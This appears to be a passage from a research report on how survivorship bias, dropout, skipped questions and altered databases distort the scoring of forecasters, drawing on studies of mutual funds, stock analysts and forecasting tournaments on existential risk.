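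Forecasters can also backfill their records by adding a forecast after they know its result. For example, someone might call an election correctly, then join a public forecasting site and mention the call in their biography. Readers can guard against this by counting only forecasts that are dated before the outcome and come from a source that also kept the person's other forecasts.

### Fund closures since 2015

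Poor funds still disappear faster than good ones. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) ranked US equity funds by their returns from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to them by the end of 2025. Some 23% of the funds in the worst quarter had merged or liquidated, compared with 10% in the best quarter. Another 27% of the worst and 22% of the best had changed investment style, which also took them out of the comparison. That left half of the worst funds and 69% of the best in their original category.

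Of the best-performing quarter of funds, only 12% were in the best quarter again, and 31% were in the worst. Among funds investing in large companies, 4.5% of those in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, fewer than the 6.25% expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck.

That may be true, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Of the small-company funds that ranked in the top quarter in 2016–2020, 58% ranked in the bottom quarter in 2021–2025. If each fund's luck were independent, the figure would be no more than about 25%. The funds had probably made similar bets, which paid off in one period and failed in the next. So hundreds of funds may provide only a few separate tests, just as 20 questions about one currency crisis do.

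Researchers also disagree about how to count a fund that has closed. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) treats an actively managed fund as a success only if it both survived and beat the average index-tracking fund. Of the active funds investing in large growth companies 20 years ago, 66% had closed by June 2026 and fewer than 1% had succeeded. S&P's SPIVA scorecard also counts closed funds as underperformers. Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley object to this, arguing that the scorecard's method understates the performance of active funds, particularly bond funds, in a study summarised in the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *New Study Finds SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Understates Performance* (2026). The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) discloses that an industry body supported the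 study.

They have a point, because a fund can merge after good years as well as bad ones. This hardly matters for the large growth funds, since even among the survivors fewer than 3% beat the index-trackers, but it could change the result of a closer comparison. Carhart and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each fund's returns in the average until the month it disappeared. A fair scorer of forecasters would likewise count the forecasts people made before they stopped, without deleting those people from the record or assuming that their later forecasts would have been bad.

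### Forecasters are not funds

Hendricks and colleagues list "forecasting services whose future depends on the accuracy of their predictions" among the things that competition weeds out. This applies much more to a firm whose clients check its numbers and cancel their subscriptions than to a newspaper columnist.

A closed fund leaves behind percentage returns that researchers can put back into the sample, although Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of their 725 vanished funds. A pundit who goes quiet leaves remarks scattered through old newspapers and broadcasts, many of them with no date or probability attached. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a warning that there may be trouble ahead in the Gulf. Researchers can measure survivorship bias in funds by comparing the survivors with all funds, but they usually lack the data to do the same for pundits.

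Second, nothing forces an inaccurate pundit to stop. A fund shrinks when investors take their money out, but a commentator whose audience comes for the arguments or the jokes can be wrong for decades. If pundits leave for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, those who remain could be a fair sample of the profession, even if they are few. They could even be less accurate than the profession as a whole, if the best forecasters leave public life to make private forecasts for employers who pay for accuracy. It would therefore be a mistake to mark every pundit down by some equivalent of the one point a year from finance.

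Tournaments are more like funds, because the organisers know who entered and still hold the forecasts of those who left. People who stop answering do cause other problems. If the official's forecaster earned those scores in a tournament, her argument is less open to this objection than if she were relying on a famous commentator.

### Remembered and forgotten futurists

Many of the dates that people made predictions about in the 1960s have now passed, so scorers can use those predictions to test long-range forecasting. But they have to choose whose predictions to look up, and the easiest forecasters to think of are the ones people remember. Being spectacularly right or wrong helps a forecaster to be remembered. Arthur C. Clarke is famous partly for proposing communications satellites in geostationary orbit in 1945, nearly 20 years before the first one flew. Paul Ehrlich is famous partly for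 warning in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen.

Suppose 200 futurists each made ten predictions in 1965, and every prediction had a 20% chance of coming true. Luck alone would give about seven of them five or more hits. If people remember only those seven, someone who scores only the famous futurists will find a hit rate of 52%. About 21 of the 200 would get every prediction wrong. If people remember them too, as cautionary tales, the hit rate among the famous falls to 12%. Scoring all 200 gives the true figure of 20%.

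A hit rate for famous futurists is therefore hard to interpret, whether high or low, unless the scorer explains how they chose the names. A better method is to take the names from a list made before the outcomes were known, as Elton and colleagues did with the funds of 1976. A scorer could look up everyone who contributed to a particular 1965 magazine issue about the year 2000, including those now forgotten, and score every dated prediction they made. The editors will have left out many forecasters, perhaps for bad reasons, but they could not have left anyone out for being wrong about 2000.

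## Stock analysts: rankings, careers and exit

Anyone scoring stock analysts can get their names and dated forecasts from commercial databases, which collect them from brokerage firms and keep the forecasts of people who later quit. The best-known database is the Institutional Brokers Estimate System (I/B/E/S). Its file of US earnings forecasts for 1983 to 2000 covers 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages, according to *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003). The average analyst stayed in the file for a little over four years, so researchers can compare many leavers with those who remained.

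This section covers *sell-side* analysts, who work for brokerages and publish research for the brokerages' clients. They forecast companies' earnings per share, set price targets, and recommend buying, holding or selling the shares. Researchers have mostly scored the earnings forecasts, which resolve when the company reports its results, and the recommendations, which they judge by how the shares then perform against similar shares.

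### Scoring earnings forecasts

Some companies' earnings are much harder to forecast than others', so Hong and Kubik rank analysts only against others who covered the same company in the same year. They use each analyst's latest forecast from the first half of the year, so that nobody gains by waiting until December, and convert the rank to a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

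The most accurate of eight analysts gets 100, the third gets 71 and the last gets 0. Each analyst's overall score is the average over all the companies they covered in three years.

Luck still matters a lot. An analyst covers about nine companies a year, or 28 in three years. If analysts differed only by luck, and their luck on each company was independent, their overall scores would have a standard deviation of about 6. The actual standard deviation was 8.2. Some of the difference may be skill, but some comes from analysts who cover few companies and from companies that few analysts cover, since when only two analysts cover a company, one gets 100 and the other gets 0.

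### Does accuracy last?

For two decades, studies usually found no sign that some analysts forecast earnings better than others. *A Re-Examination of Financial Analysts' Differential Earnings Forecast Accuracy* (Sinha, Brown and Das, 1997) lists six such studies from 1976 to 1991, all of which looked for differences within a single sample. Sinha and colleagues also identified the better analysts in one period and checked how they did in the next, and they concluded that some analysts' forecasts deserve more weight than others'.

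They found the strongest persistence when they picked analysts on one year's results. If skill were fixed, a longer record should work better because it averages out more luck, so the finding would fit an advantage that fades. Hong and Kubik found that about a quarter of the companies an analyst covers each year are new to that analyst, so a three-year-old score partly reflects companies the analyst no longer follows.

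Results for recommendations are similar. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2004), in *Do Security Analysts Exhibit Persistent Differences in Stock Picking Ability?*, found that analysts whose past recommendation changes had earned the most continued to beat other analysts, while those whose changes had earned the least continued to trail. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, sorted analysts into fifths every half-year by the results of their recent upgrades and downgrades. The best fifth's next calls beat the worst fifth's by roughly 2.4 percentage points or more over five days.

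Those five days run from two days before the recommendation to two days after it, so they include any price jump that the recommendation itself causes. An analyst with a large following can look like a good forecaster year after year because clients act on whatever the analyst publishes. Forecasters of elections and wars mostly don't have this problem. Client reactions can't explain the whole result, since Mikhail and colleagues also found excess returns over the following one and three months.

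### Star rankings

A client who wants a good analyst will probably look at a published ranking. The magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers every year and names the winners in each industry to its All-America team, and analysts lobby for votes. *The Wall Street Journal* calculated its list from the returns on analysts' recommendations.

Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, studied the *Institutional Investor* and *Wall Street Journal* rankings from 1993 to 2005. HKUST (2013) gives their sample as 5,941 analysts. Measures of recognition predicted a place on either list better than measures of performance did. The exception was analysts already on the *Journal*'s list, who kept their place only by making good recommendations. Emery and Li found that in the year after selection, the *Institutional Investor* stars were no better than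 other analysts, and the *Journal* stars' recommendations were significantly worse.

Regression to the mean can explain why stars fall back to the average, but not why they fall below it. They may fall below it because a list based on last year's returns fills up with people who recommended whatever kind of share had just done well. If that kind of share then does badly, they do badly together, as the small-company funds did.

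Other researchers have found that the stars are better. In *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, Fang and Yasuda report that All-America analysts made better recommendations both before and after their election. *Institutional Investor*, the magazine that runs the poll, reported in *Star Analysts' Stock Picks Pay Off* that the advantage was about 0.6 percentage points a month for investors who traded on the day of the recommendation. Waiting one day halved it for "buy" calls and removed it for "sell" calls. In *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal*, Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson (2015) compared four lists of stars from 2003 to 2013 and found that following the *Journal*'s list gave the best returns, 1.58% a month.

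So the evidence on the *Journal*'s list is mixed and depends on the years and the test. The All-America result is easier to reconcile with Emery and Li's. The voters are the clients who hear the recommendations first, so a small advantage that disappears within a day or so could win their votes but be worth almost nothing to anyone who reads the ranking later.

### Who gets ahead

Hong and Kubik called a brokerage "high-status" if it was among the ten or so with the most All-America analysts, and counted moves into and out of this group. The table shows the yearly chance of such a move for analysts with at least three years' experience, and how much that chance differed for analysts with extreme records.

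| | Moves down from a high-status firm | Moves up to one |
|---|---|---|
| All analysts | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | 4.8 points higher | 1.4 points lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 2.5 points lower (could be chance) | 1.1 points higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 3.2 points lower | 2.5 points higher |

Hong and Kubik find that more accurate analysts are more likely to be promoted. But optimism, meaning how often an analyst's forecast is above the average of the others', is associated with more than twice as large an increase in the chance of promotion, even among analysts of similar accuracy. They think this is because optimistic forecasts help brokerages sell shares and win investment-banking business.

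Two further results support this explanation. Inaccuracy hurt analysts less when they covered companies whose share offerings their own firm had managed. In 1996–2000, during the boom in technology shares, the least accurate analysts' extra risk of moving down almost vanished. Hong and Kubik's example from those years is Merrill Lynch, where Henry Blodget replaced Jonathan Cohen. Cohen relied on valuation models and would not go along with company managers' numbers, while Blodget was readier to accept them. After the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill assigned him to cover Microsoft, a job many analysts wanted.

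The bias can also change over the year. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic, and their last relatively pessimistic, for banks that might one day employ them. Early optimism flatters the managers, and late pessimism lets them announce results that beat the forecast. Ke and Yu (2006) found that, among analysts in general, those who followed this pattern were less likely to lose their jobs. A scorer who looks only at the first forecasts, or only at the last, would miss the switch from optimism to pessimism.

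### Why junior analysts stay near the consensus

Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1999), in *Does Forecast Accuracy Matter to Security Analysts?*, found that analysts were more likely to leave their jobs if they were less accurate than their peers. Neither their absolute accuracy nor the profits from their recommendations made a difference. So if a recession makes everyone's forecasts equally wrong, those errors shouldn't put anyone's job in more danger.

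An analyst with no insight into a company can therefore avoid a low score by looking at what the others have published and choosing a figure in the middle. Suppose seven analysts forecast a company's earnings and one publishes the middle figure. If earnings come in above it, the three analysts with lower figures have larger errors. If earnings come in below it, the three with higher figures do. Either way, at least three of the other six do worse, so the analyst in the middle can't score below 50 on Hong and Kubik's scale.

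Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus than experienced analysts, publish later and revise their forecasts more often. Inaccurate forecasts are more likely to end an inexperienced analyst's career than an experienced one's. The same is true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even among equally accurate analysts.

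The analysts who remain may therefore be partly selected for caution. Suppose 1,000 new analysts are equally accurate, but half make bold forecasts and half make cautious ones. If 15% of the cautious analysts and 25% of the bold ones leave each year, 98 cautious and 28 bold analysts remain after ten years, and the bold share has fallen from 50% to 22%. The remaining analysts' forecasts will also be closer together, and a client could easily mistake this agreement for a sign that a company's earnings are easy to predict.

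This effect is weaker in practice than in the example. Experienced analysts depart further from the consensus than juniors do, so the freedom that comes with seniority seems to outweigh any selection for caution. Using data from 1991 to 2007, Yin and Zhang found in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* that analysts who were behind partway through the year then became bolder than those who were ahead, especially if they were inexperienced. An analyst who is already likely to rank poorly has little reason to be cautious. A bold forecast can therefore come from a secure senior analyst who really disagrees with the consensus or from a junior one trying to catch up.

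### Where the leavers go

Hong and colleagues counted disappearance from the database as a bad outcome because they thought few analysts left for better jobs. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) checked this assumption in *Navigating Wall Street*, using LinkedIn and similar sites for 2007 to 2013. They first repeated the earlier test and found that the least accurate 5% of analysts were 3.6 percentage points more likely than others to disappear the following year, close to the 3.8 in the original study.

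Cen and colleagues then traced 1,825 analysts who had left. Of these, 587 (32%) had gone straight to the *buy side*, the funds and other institutions that invest money and keep their research private. This group had been no less accurate than the analysts who stayed, and those who went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital had been more accurate. When Cen and colleagues excluded the buy-side group, the link between inaccuracy and disappearance became stronger.

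The 32% share who moved to the buy side may be too high, because the researchers could trace only 56% of the people they looked for, and someone with a good new job is probably more likely to keep an online profile. If none of the untraced people had gone to the buy side, the share would be 18%, which is still large enough to matter.

Cen and colleagues also found that bold analysts were more likely to move to the buy side than to stay where they were, so some of the bold forecasters who disappeared in the earlier study may have left for better-paid work. The analysts still publishing would be a cautious group either way. But unlike closed funds, which had mostly done worse than the survivors, the analysts who left include some of the best forecasters as well as some of the worst.

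### Past records that changed

All this research assumes that the database still shows what analysts originally published. Ljungqvist and colleagues tested this by comparing seven copies of the I/B/E/S file of stock recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Each pair of copies should have matched on the dates they had in common, but 1.6% to 21.7% of the records changed from one copy to the next. The worst case was the 2004 copy, where 92,244 of the 450,225 records were gone by the end of 2005. Across all the copies, the researchers counted 131,413 deletions, 74,214 additions, 23,838 records that had lost the analyst's name and 15,828 changed recommendations.

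An early draft reached the press in 2007, and *Analyst Back Dating Scandal* (Ritholtz, 2007) treated it as possible evidence that someone had been altering old records to make them look better. Thomson Financial, which owned the database, gave a clerical explanation. Its clerks kept a table that translated each brokerage's wording into a five-point scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". If a brokerage changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might type the new wording over the old, and every past "market perform" from that brokerage would be missing from the next copy of the database. In September 2001 one brokerage lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way, and they didn't come back until November 2002.

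Most of the altered recommendations had a different cause. Brokerages that adopted a new rating scale sometimes asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations to it, so the converted records no longer matched what investors had read at the time.

The carelessness mattered because it didn't affect all records equally. In every copy, bold recommendations were more likely than others to have changed. Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated their test of persistence on a corrected file and found that the 2001, 2002 and 2004 copies had exaggerated persistence by 15%, 20% and 7%. Other errors made analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected file. The main finding still held in the corrected file, where analysts who had picked stocks well in the past did better than those who had picked badly.

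Thomson changed its procedures in 2007 and planned a version of the file that would show recommendations as analysts first made them. Similar problems have occurred since. Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, found that analysts' identities began to disappear from the I/B/E/S earnings file in January 2017, well over a year before the vendor announced the change. By August 2021 the file no longer identified the analyst behind 21% of annual forecasts for companies outside the United States, compared with about 1% for US companies. Law could recover just over half of the missing identities from another file.

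A forecast about 2060 has to stay unaltered for decades before anyone can score it. The safest arrangement is for several people to keep dated copies so that a later scorer can compare them, as Ljungqvist and colleagues did.

### Feedback every quarter

Companies report earnings every quarter, so an analyst who covers nine of them, and the analyst's employer, can compare about 36 forecasts a year with the results. Someone who forecasts the state of AI in 2060 gets no results for decades, and neither do the people who decide whether to hire, fund or quote that forecaster.

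Those people can see at once how far a forecast is from everyone else's. If they treat distance from the consensus as a sign of poor judgment, as brokerages seem to have done with junior analysts, a bold long-range forecaster is penalized immediately and may not live to be rewarded for being right. Forecasters could also be pushed toward boldness, since a startling forecast about 2060 gets attention and can't be proved wrong for a long time. We can't tell from the studies of analysts which pressure is stronger.

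Either kind of pressure matters to the official if she hears twenty specialists give similar figures for the risk of extinction by 2100. Their agreement is strong evidence of what people who study the subject conclude if they reached their figures separately, but if most of them first looked at the others' figures and moved towards the middle, she has heard a few opinions repeated many times.

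## Dropouts and skipped questions in forecasting panels

The official's twenty specialists may also be the only ones who replied. If she wrote to a hundred, she knows what a fifth of them think and has to guess about the rest. Organisers of tournaments and surveys have the same problem, because some people never answer the invitation and others skip questions, stop updating their forecasts or leave before the end. An organiser who kept the entry list at least knows who is missing, whereas no such list exists for futurists who have been forgotten. How much the missing answers matter depends on why they are missing.

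### Why an answer is missing

Answers are *missing completely at random* when their absence is unrelated to the forecasters and to what they would have said. If a server fault deletes a random tenth of a tournament's forecasts, the rest are still a fair sample, and the average score is only a little noisier.

*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which some people are more likely to be missing than others, but only for reasons the organisers have on record. Climate specialists might quit a tournament more often than AI specialists because most of the questions are about AI. The overall average then gives AI specialists too much weight, but the organisers know everyone's field and can correct for this if the quitters in each field forecast as well as the stayers.

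Answers are *missing not at random* when the reason they are missing is tied to the missing value. A forecaster who has no idea whether a coalition government will survive may skip the question because she expects to score badly, so the score she would have received is never observed.

If a forecaster quits only because of a run of bad scores, their answers are missing at random. The organisers have those scores, so they can use someone who stayed with equally bad scores as a fair stand-in. If the forecaster also quit because they had stopped following the news, which the organisers don't know, the answers are not missing at random, and the stand-in will forecast better than the person who left would have. The organisers can't test which is true without the missing answers.

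### People who never reply

In a 2022 survey of AI researchers about the future of their field, 17% of those invited replied. Suppose half of the respondents said that AI was quite likely to cause a catastrophe. If we assume nothing about the views of the other 83%, the share of all invited researchers who hold this view could be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%.

Those limits are extreme, but even a modest difference in willingness to reply can distort the result substantially. If 25% of worried researchers and 14% of unworried ones answer, and the overall response rate is 17%, then about 27% of researchers are worried, compared with 40% of respondents. People who worry about AI are plausibly more willing to answer a survey about it, though the busiest researchers may also be the ones building the most advanced systems, and they could be more or less worried than others.

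Repeated surveys are also hard to compare because different people reply each time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968, and its members change over time. Suppose five economists expect inflation of 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 4%, an average of 3%. The next quarter, the two who said 4% have left and the other three have each raised their forecast by half a percentage point. The average falls to 2.8%, although everyone who answered twice now expects more inflation. The economists Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams criticised interpreting changes in such averages as changes of mind, and recommended following individual forecasters instead. The same caution applies to headlines about AI researchers becoming more worried since the last survey.

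Changing membership also makes it harder to give better forecasters more weight. Carlos Capistrán and Allan Timmermann pointed out that the usual statistical methods for choosing weights need a history of forecasts from the same people, which a changing panel doesn't provide. They found that a plain average, corrected for its past bias, worked well.

### Who left the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

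The reported dropout rates for the tournament were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Applied to the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters who took part, those rates would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters, reducing the experts' share of participants from 47% to 35%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. One participant recalled needing about 90 minutes for a first forecast on one question about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, by which time their memory of the details had faded. A superforecaster recalled that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, although discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Superforecasters already forecast as a hobby, so they probably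 accepted this workload more easily than, for example, a biologist running a laboratory.

The experts who stayed may therefore be unusual. Even those who joined were not a random sample of their fields, since they had answered an open call and the organisers chose among hundreds of applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement prioritise preventing human extinction. One reader of the results suggested that experts willing to finish such an odd project are probably also more open to unorthodox ideas, such as that AI could kill everyone. If so, the experts' median of 6% is too high to represent specialists in general.

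This is a guess, and the opposite is possible, because the specialists most alarmed about AI may have felt that they had more urgent things to do. But the organisers of a tournament like this one can check part of it. Participants gave their own forecasts before they joined a team, so the organisers can compare the early forecasts of people who later left with those of people who stayed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a persuasion experiment on a different subject, includes this kind of comparison. Its dropouts trusted AI slightly more than other participants did but held similar views on the conspiracy theories beforehand. A similar result for the tournament would make it less likely that the dropouts had shifted the experts' median by leaving, but the official would learn nothing from it about experts who never applied.

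Some participants stayed but stopped trying. One thought this was a reason, though not the main one, why superforecasters and experts never converged, and said that posting in the forum was optional once the two groups began talking. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A third remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are the memories of a few people in a few teams, so they don't show how common the problem was. It would be hard to measure in any case, because dropouts show up as missing data, while careless forecasts are recorded just like careful ones.

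### Do the worse forecasters leave?

Volunteers who made few forecasts early in the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition tended to be less accurate later. If people who quit resemble people who barely take part, a group's average score improves when they leave, even though nobody in it has become better at forecasting.

Forecasters also leave because someone else hires them. Some of the stock analysts who disappeared from the databases had left to work for investment funds, and a tournament can similarly lose a good forecaster to a paying client.

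Departures also affect the evidence that skill lasts, because the Good Judgment Project's correlations between one season and the next include only people who forecast in both. Suppose scores in two seasons would correlate at 0.5 if everyone took part twice, but the worse-scoring half quit after the first. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among those who return is only 0.33, because they are more alike in skill and luck accounts for more of the differences between their scores. So if low scorers were the most likely to quit, the true season-to-season reliability was higher than the 0.37 to 0.44 that the researchers measured. The loss of repeat losers also hid some of the persistence in the fund studies.

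### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster who stays in the panel can improve their average score by skipping certain questions, without getting any better at forecasting. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) worked out which ones in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A forecaster who knows the exact probability *q* of every event has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) on each question. If their average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, their expected score is worse than that average on any question with a probability between 20% and 80%. On a 30% event, for example, they score 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, for an expected score of 0.21. To get the best average, they should answer only questions with probabilities below 20% or above 80%.

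A forecaster with an average score of 0.16 will worsen that average with any forecast between 40% and 60%, whatever the outcome. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.2025 at best, when the event doesn't happen.

Skipping questions can greatly improve a forecaster's average score. Suppose that half of a site's questions are about events with a 10% chance and half are about events with a 40% chance. Someone who knows these probabilities and answers everything will average 0.165. If they skip the harder half, they will average 0.09, although they know no more than before. A question about whether humanity will be extinct by 2030 is nearly ideal for improving an average, since a forecaster can say 0.1% and be almost sure of a score close to zero.

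Many tournaments subtract the crowd's score from each forecaster's, which removes the advantage of easy questions but creates a different reason to skip some. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by at least ten times that much, so this perfect forecast would lower their average. A forecaster who wants a good average on such a site therefore has a reason to skip questions about unlikely disasters, although these are the events the official most wants someone to think about.

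If a site adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, forecasters have a reason to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose two people give an event 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the first two get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, and the copier gets 0.16, where lower is better. If it does happen, they average 0.40 and the copier gets 0.36. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way because the Brier score grows faster than the error. One researcher, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who always copied the crowd's median could reach the site's top 100 within a few months under the scoring rules of the time.

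Forecasters can have good reasons to skip questions. Someone who knows what they don't know is a useful adviser, and Sempere and Lawsen accept that selective answering may direct people's attention to where it does most good. But a score earned this way reflects only the questions the forecaster chose. When the official asks that person about 2100, she may well be asking a question they would have skipped.

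### Filling the gaps

A scorer who wants to compare people despite the gaps has several options, each of which depends on an assumption about the missing answers.

The simplest way to handle dropouts is to keep scoring their last forecasts. This assumes they would never have changed their minds. Suppose two people both give an event a 30% chance on the first day of a 100-day question, and one of them then leaves. On day 50, news makes the event look nearly certain, the remaining forecaster moves to 95%, and the event happens. Averaged over all 100 days, the remaining forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the dropout's is 0.49, although their forecasts were identical until the news came. A fairer test of the kind of skill that matters for 2100 is to score everyone's forecasts as they stood on a date when all were still taking part.

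Another option is to penalise people for the time they go without a forecast. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) starts from a flaw in the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast. For each question, the site compared a person's daily Brier scores with the median forecaster's, then multiplied the difference by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. This rewards people who are right early, but it also penalises people more for being wrong early. Suppose two people give 25% to an event that happens, one for both days of a two-day question and the other only on the second day. The first person's penalty is twice as large.

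To fix this, Schuler and colleagues proposed giving each day without a forecast the worst possible score and counting later days more heavily than earlier ones. The forecaster who was wrong on both days then scores 0.56 and the latecomer 0.74, where lower is better. The rule gives people a strong reason to answer early, but the worst possible score is a poor estimate of how a missing person would have done. Anyone can get 0.25 by forecasting 50%, so a good forecaster who falls ill halfway through could end up with a worse score than someone who knew nothing.

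When the goal is to measure skill rather than encourage participation, Schuler and colleagues prefer item-response models, which are borrowed from school testing and can compare people who answered different questions. These models usually assume that people would have done as well on the questions they skipped as their skill and the questions' difficulty suggest. That is reasonable if someone missed a month of questions because of a holiday. But if someone skips every question on which they feel lost, the assumption fails and the model rates them too highly.

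*Reweighting* lets the people who stayed stand in for similar people who left. Suppose 40 of the 100 experts who enter a tournament have been to an effective altruism meetup, and 32 of those 40 stay to the end but only 24 of the other 60 do. The meetup-goers who stay give an average risk of 10%, and the others who stay give 2%. The plain average of all 56 is 6.6%. If the organisers weight each group by its share at the start, the average is 5.2%.

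The corrected figure is right only if the people who left each group held the same views as those who stayed. If the non-attenders who left would have said 0.5%, the true average is 4.7%. Reweighting moves the estimate in the right direction here but not far enough, because the organisers recorded meetup attendance but not what made sceptics leave.

### How wrong could the average be?

Analysts can also calculate how far off the average could be without assuming anything about the missing people. Since Brier scores run from 0 to 1, if a share *m* of the group is missing and the stayers average *s*, the average for the whole group must lie between (1 − *m*)*s* and (1 − *m*)*s* + *m*. The table applies this to two groups, using the dropout rates reported for the superforecasters and the experts and an invented average score of 0.20 for the stayers in each group.

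| Assumed average of the people who left | 19% missing | 51% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.162 to 0.352 | 0.098 to 0.608 |
| Between 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.181 to 0.219 | 0.149 to 0.251 |
| Same as the stayers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The limits in the top row are unrealistically wide. For the experts to average 0.608, everyone who left would have had to be certain and wrong on every question. The middle row is more believable, but its range for the group with 51% missing runs from very good to no better than always answering 50%. The two groups look identical when only the stayers are counted, but either could be clearly better.

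Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the same reasoning applies to the forecasts themselves. If 19% of a group is missing, the median of the whole group must lie between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the people who stayed. If 51% is missing, the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the people who left are a majority. So if the experts' median of 6% came only from those who stayed, and nobody had kept earlier answers from the rest, the official could not rule out any median for the full group without assuming something about the people who left.

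Researchers can set narrower limits when they have assigned people to groups at random, as the Good Judgment Project did with its training. Suppose 500 volunteers get training and 500 do not, and the extra work drives some people away, so 400 trained and 450 untrained volunteers finish. The trained finishers average 0.17 and the untrained ones 0.20, but part of that gap could arise because training drove away careless people while similar people in the other group stayed.

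If training can only make people more likely to quit, the untrained group contains about 50 finishers who would have left if they had been trained. Nobody knows who they are, so the researcher calculates the untrained group's average twice, once without the 50 worst forecasters and once without the 50 best. If the worst 50 average 0.40, the remaining 400 average 0.175. If the best 50 average 0.05, the remaining 400 average 0.219. The benefit of training for people who would have finished either way is therefore between 0.005 and 0.049. Statisticians call these limits *Lee bounds*, after the economist David Lee.

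*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) applies the method to an experiment in which 85% of participants in the two groups with the most demanding lessons finished, compared with 92% in the other three groups. The researchers assumed that a lesson could only discourage people from finishing, and found that uneven dropout alone could not have reversed their main results. In the conspiracy-theory experiment, 32 of the 35 people who dropped out came from the group that debated with a language model. The researchers first assumed that the experiment had not changed the dropouts' beliefs, then checked the result with Lee bounds, and the main effects remained.

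This method can't settle the comparison between experts and superforecasters. Nobody randomly assigned people to the two groups, so there is no reason to think the groups would have had similar scores, or similar views about extinction, if everyone had stayed.

### Scoring a forecast without its author

All these corrections are for forecasts that people never made or never updated. A forecast already made can be scored without correction after the forecaster leaves. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts that the tournament's participants had finished updating in October 2022, and the scores didn't depend on whether the participants were still interested. Scoring a question about 2100 can't depend on continued participation, since a forecaster who was 40 during the tournament would be 118 when the question resolves.

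To be judged decades later, a forecast needs a date, because a 5% chance of some event by 2050 means something different in 2022 than in 2049. It must also be precise enough that strangers can agree on the outcome without asking its author what it meant. Finally, someone has to keep an unaltered copy, which the history of the stock-recommendation database suggests is harder than it sounds.

A precisely worded question can still become impossible to resolve. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which can be resolved as long as he is alive and willing to say. By 2100, the judge of a similar question could be gone, along with its forecasters. A long-range question is therefore safer if it depends on a measurement that any later scorer could make, such as whether the world's population has fallen by a tenth within five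 years.

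## Scoring long-range forecasts before the date arrives

A scorer can judge forecasts about 2050 when that year arrives, given a precise question and an unaltered copy of everyone's answers. An official who needs advice today can judge the forecasters only on questions that have already resolved, and must assume that these are a fair sample of all the questions people answered. That assumption is usually false for long-range questions, because the answer affects how soon a question resolves.

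### Early answers are nearly all "yes"

Like the earlier question about civil war in Sudan, a question of the form "will X happen by 2050?" can resolve early only as "yes", unless something rules X out for good.

Suppose a site asks 100 questions of this kind in 2022, on unrelated subjects. Each event has a 40% chance of happening by 2050, and the risk is the same every year. After five years about nine of the events have happened, so nine questions have resolved, all "yes". One forecaster said 90% to everything and another said 40%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

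| Questions scored | Said 90% | Said 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 that have resolved by 2027 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| All 100, in 2050 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The second forecaster's probabilities were all exactly right, but their score in 2027 is far worse. The scores are still 0.01 and 0.36 at the end of 2049, when about 39 questions have resolved, all "yes". A forecaster who gave every question a probability of 100% would have a perfect score for 27 years.

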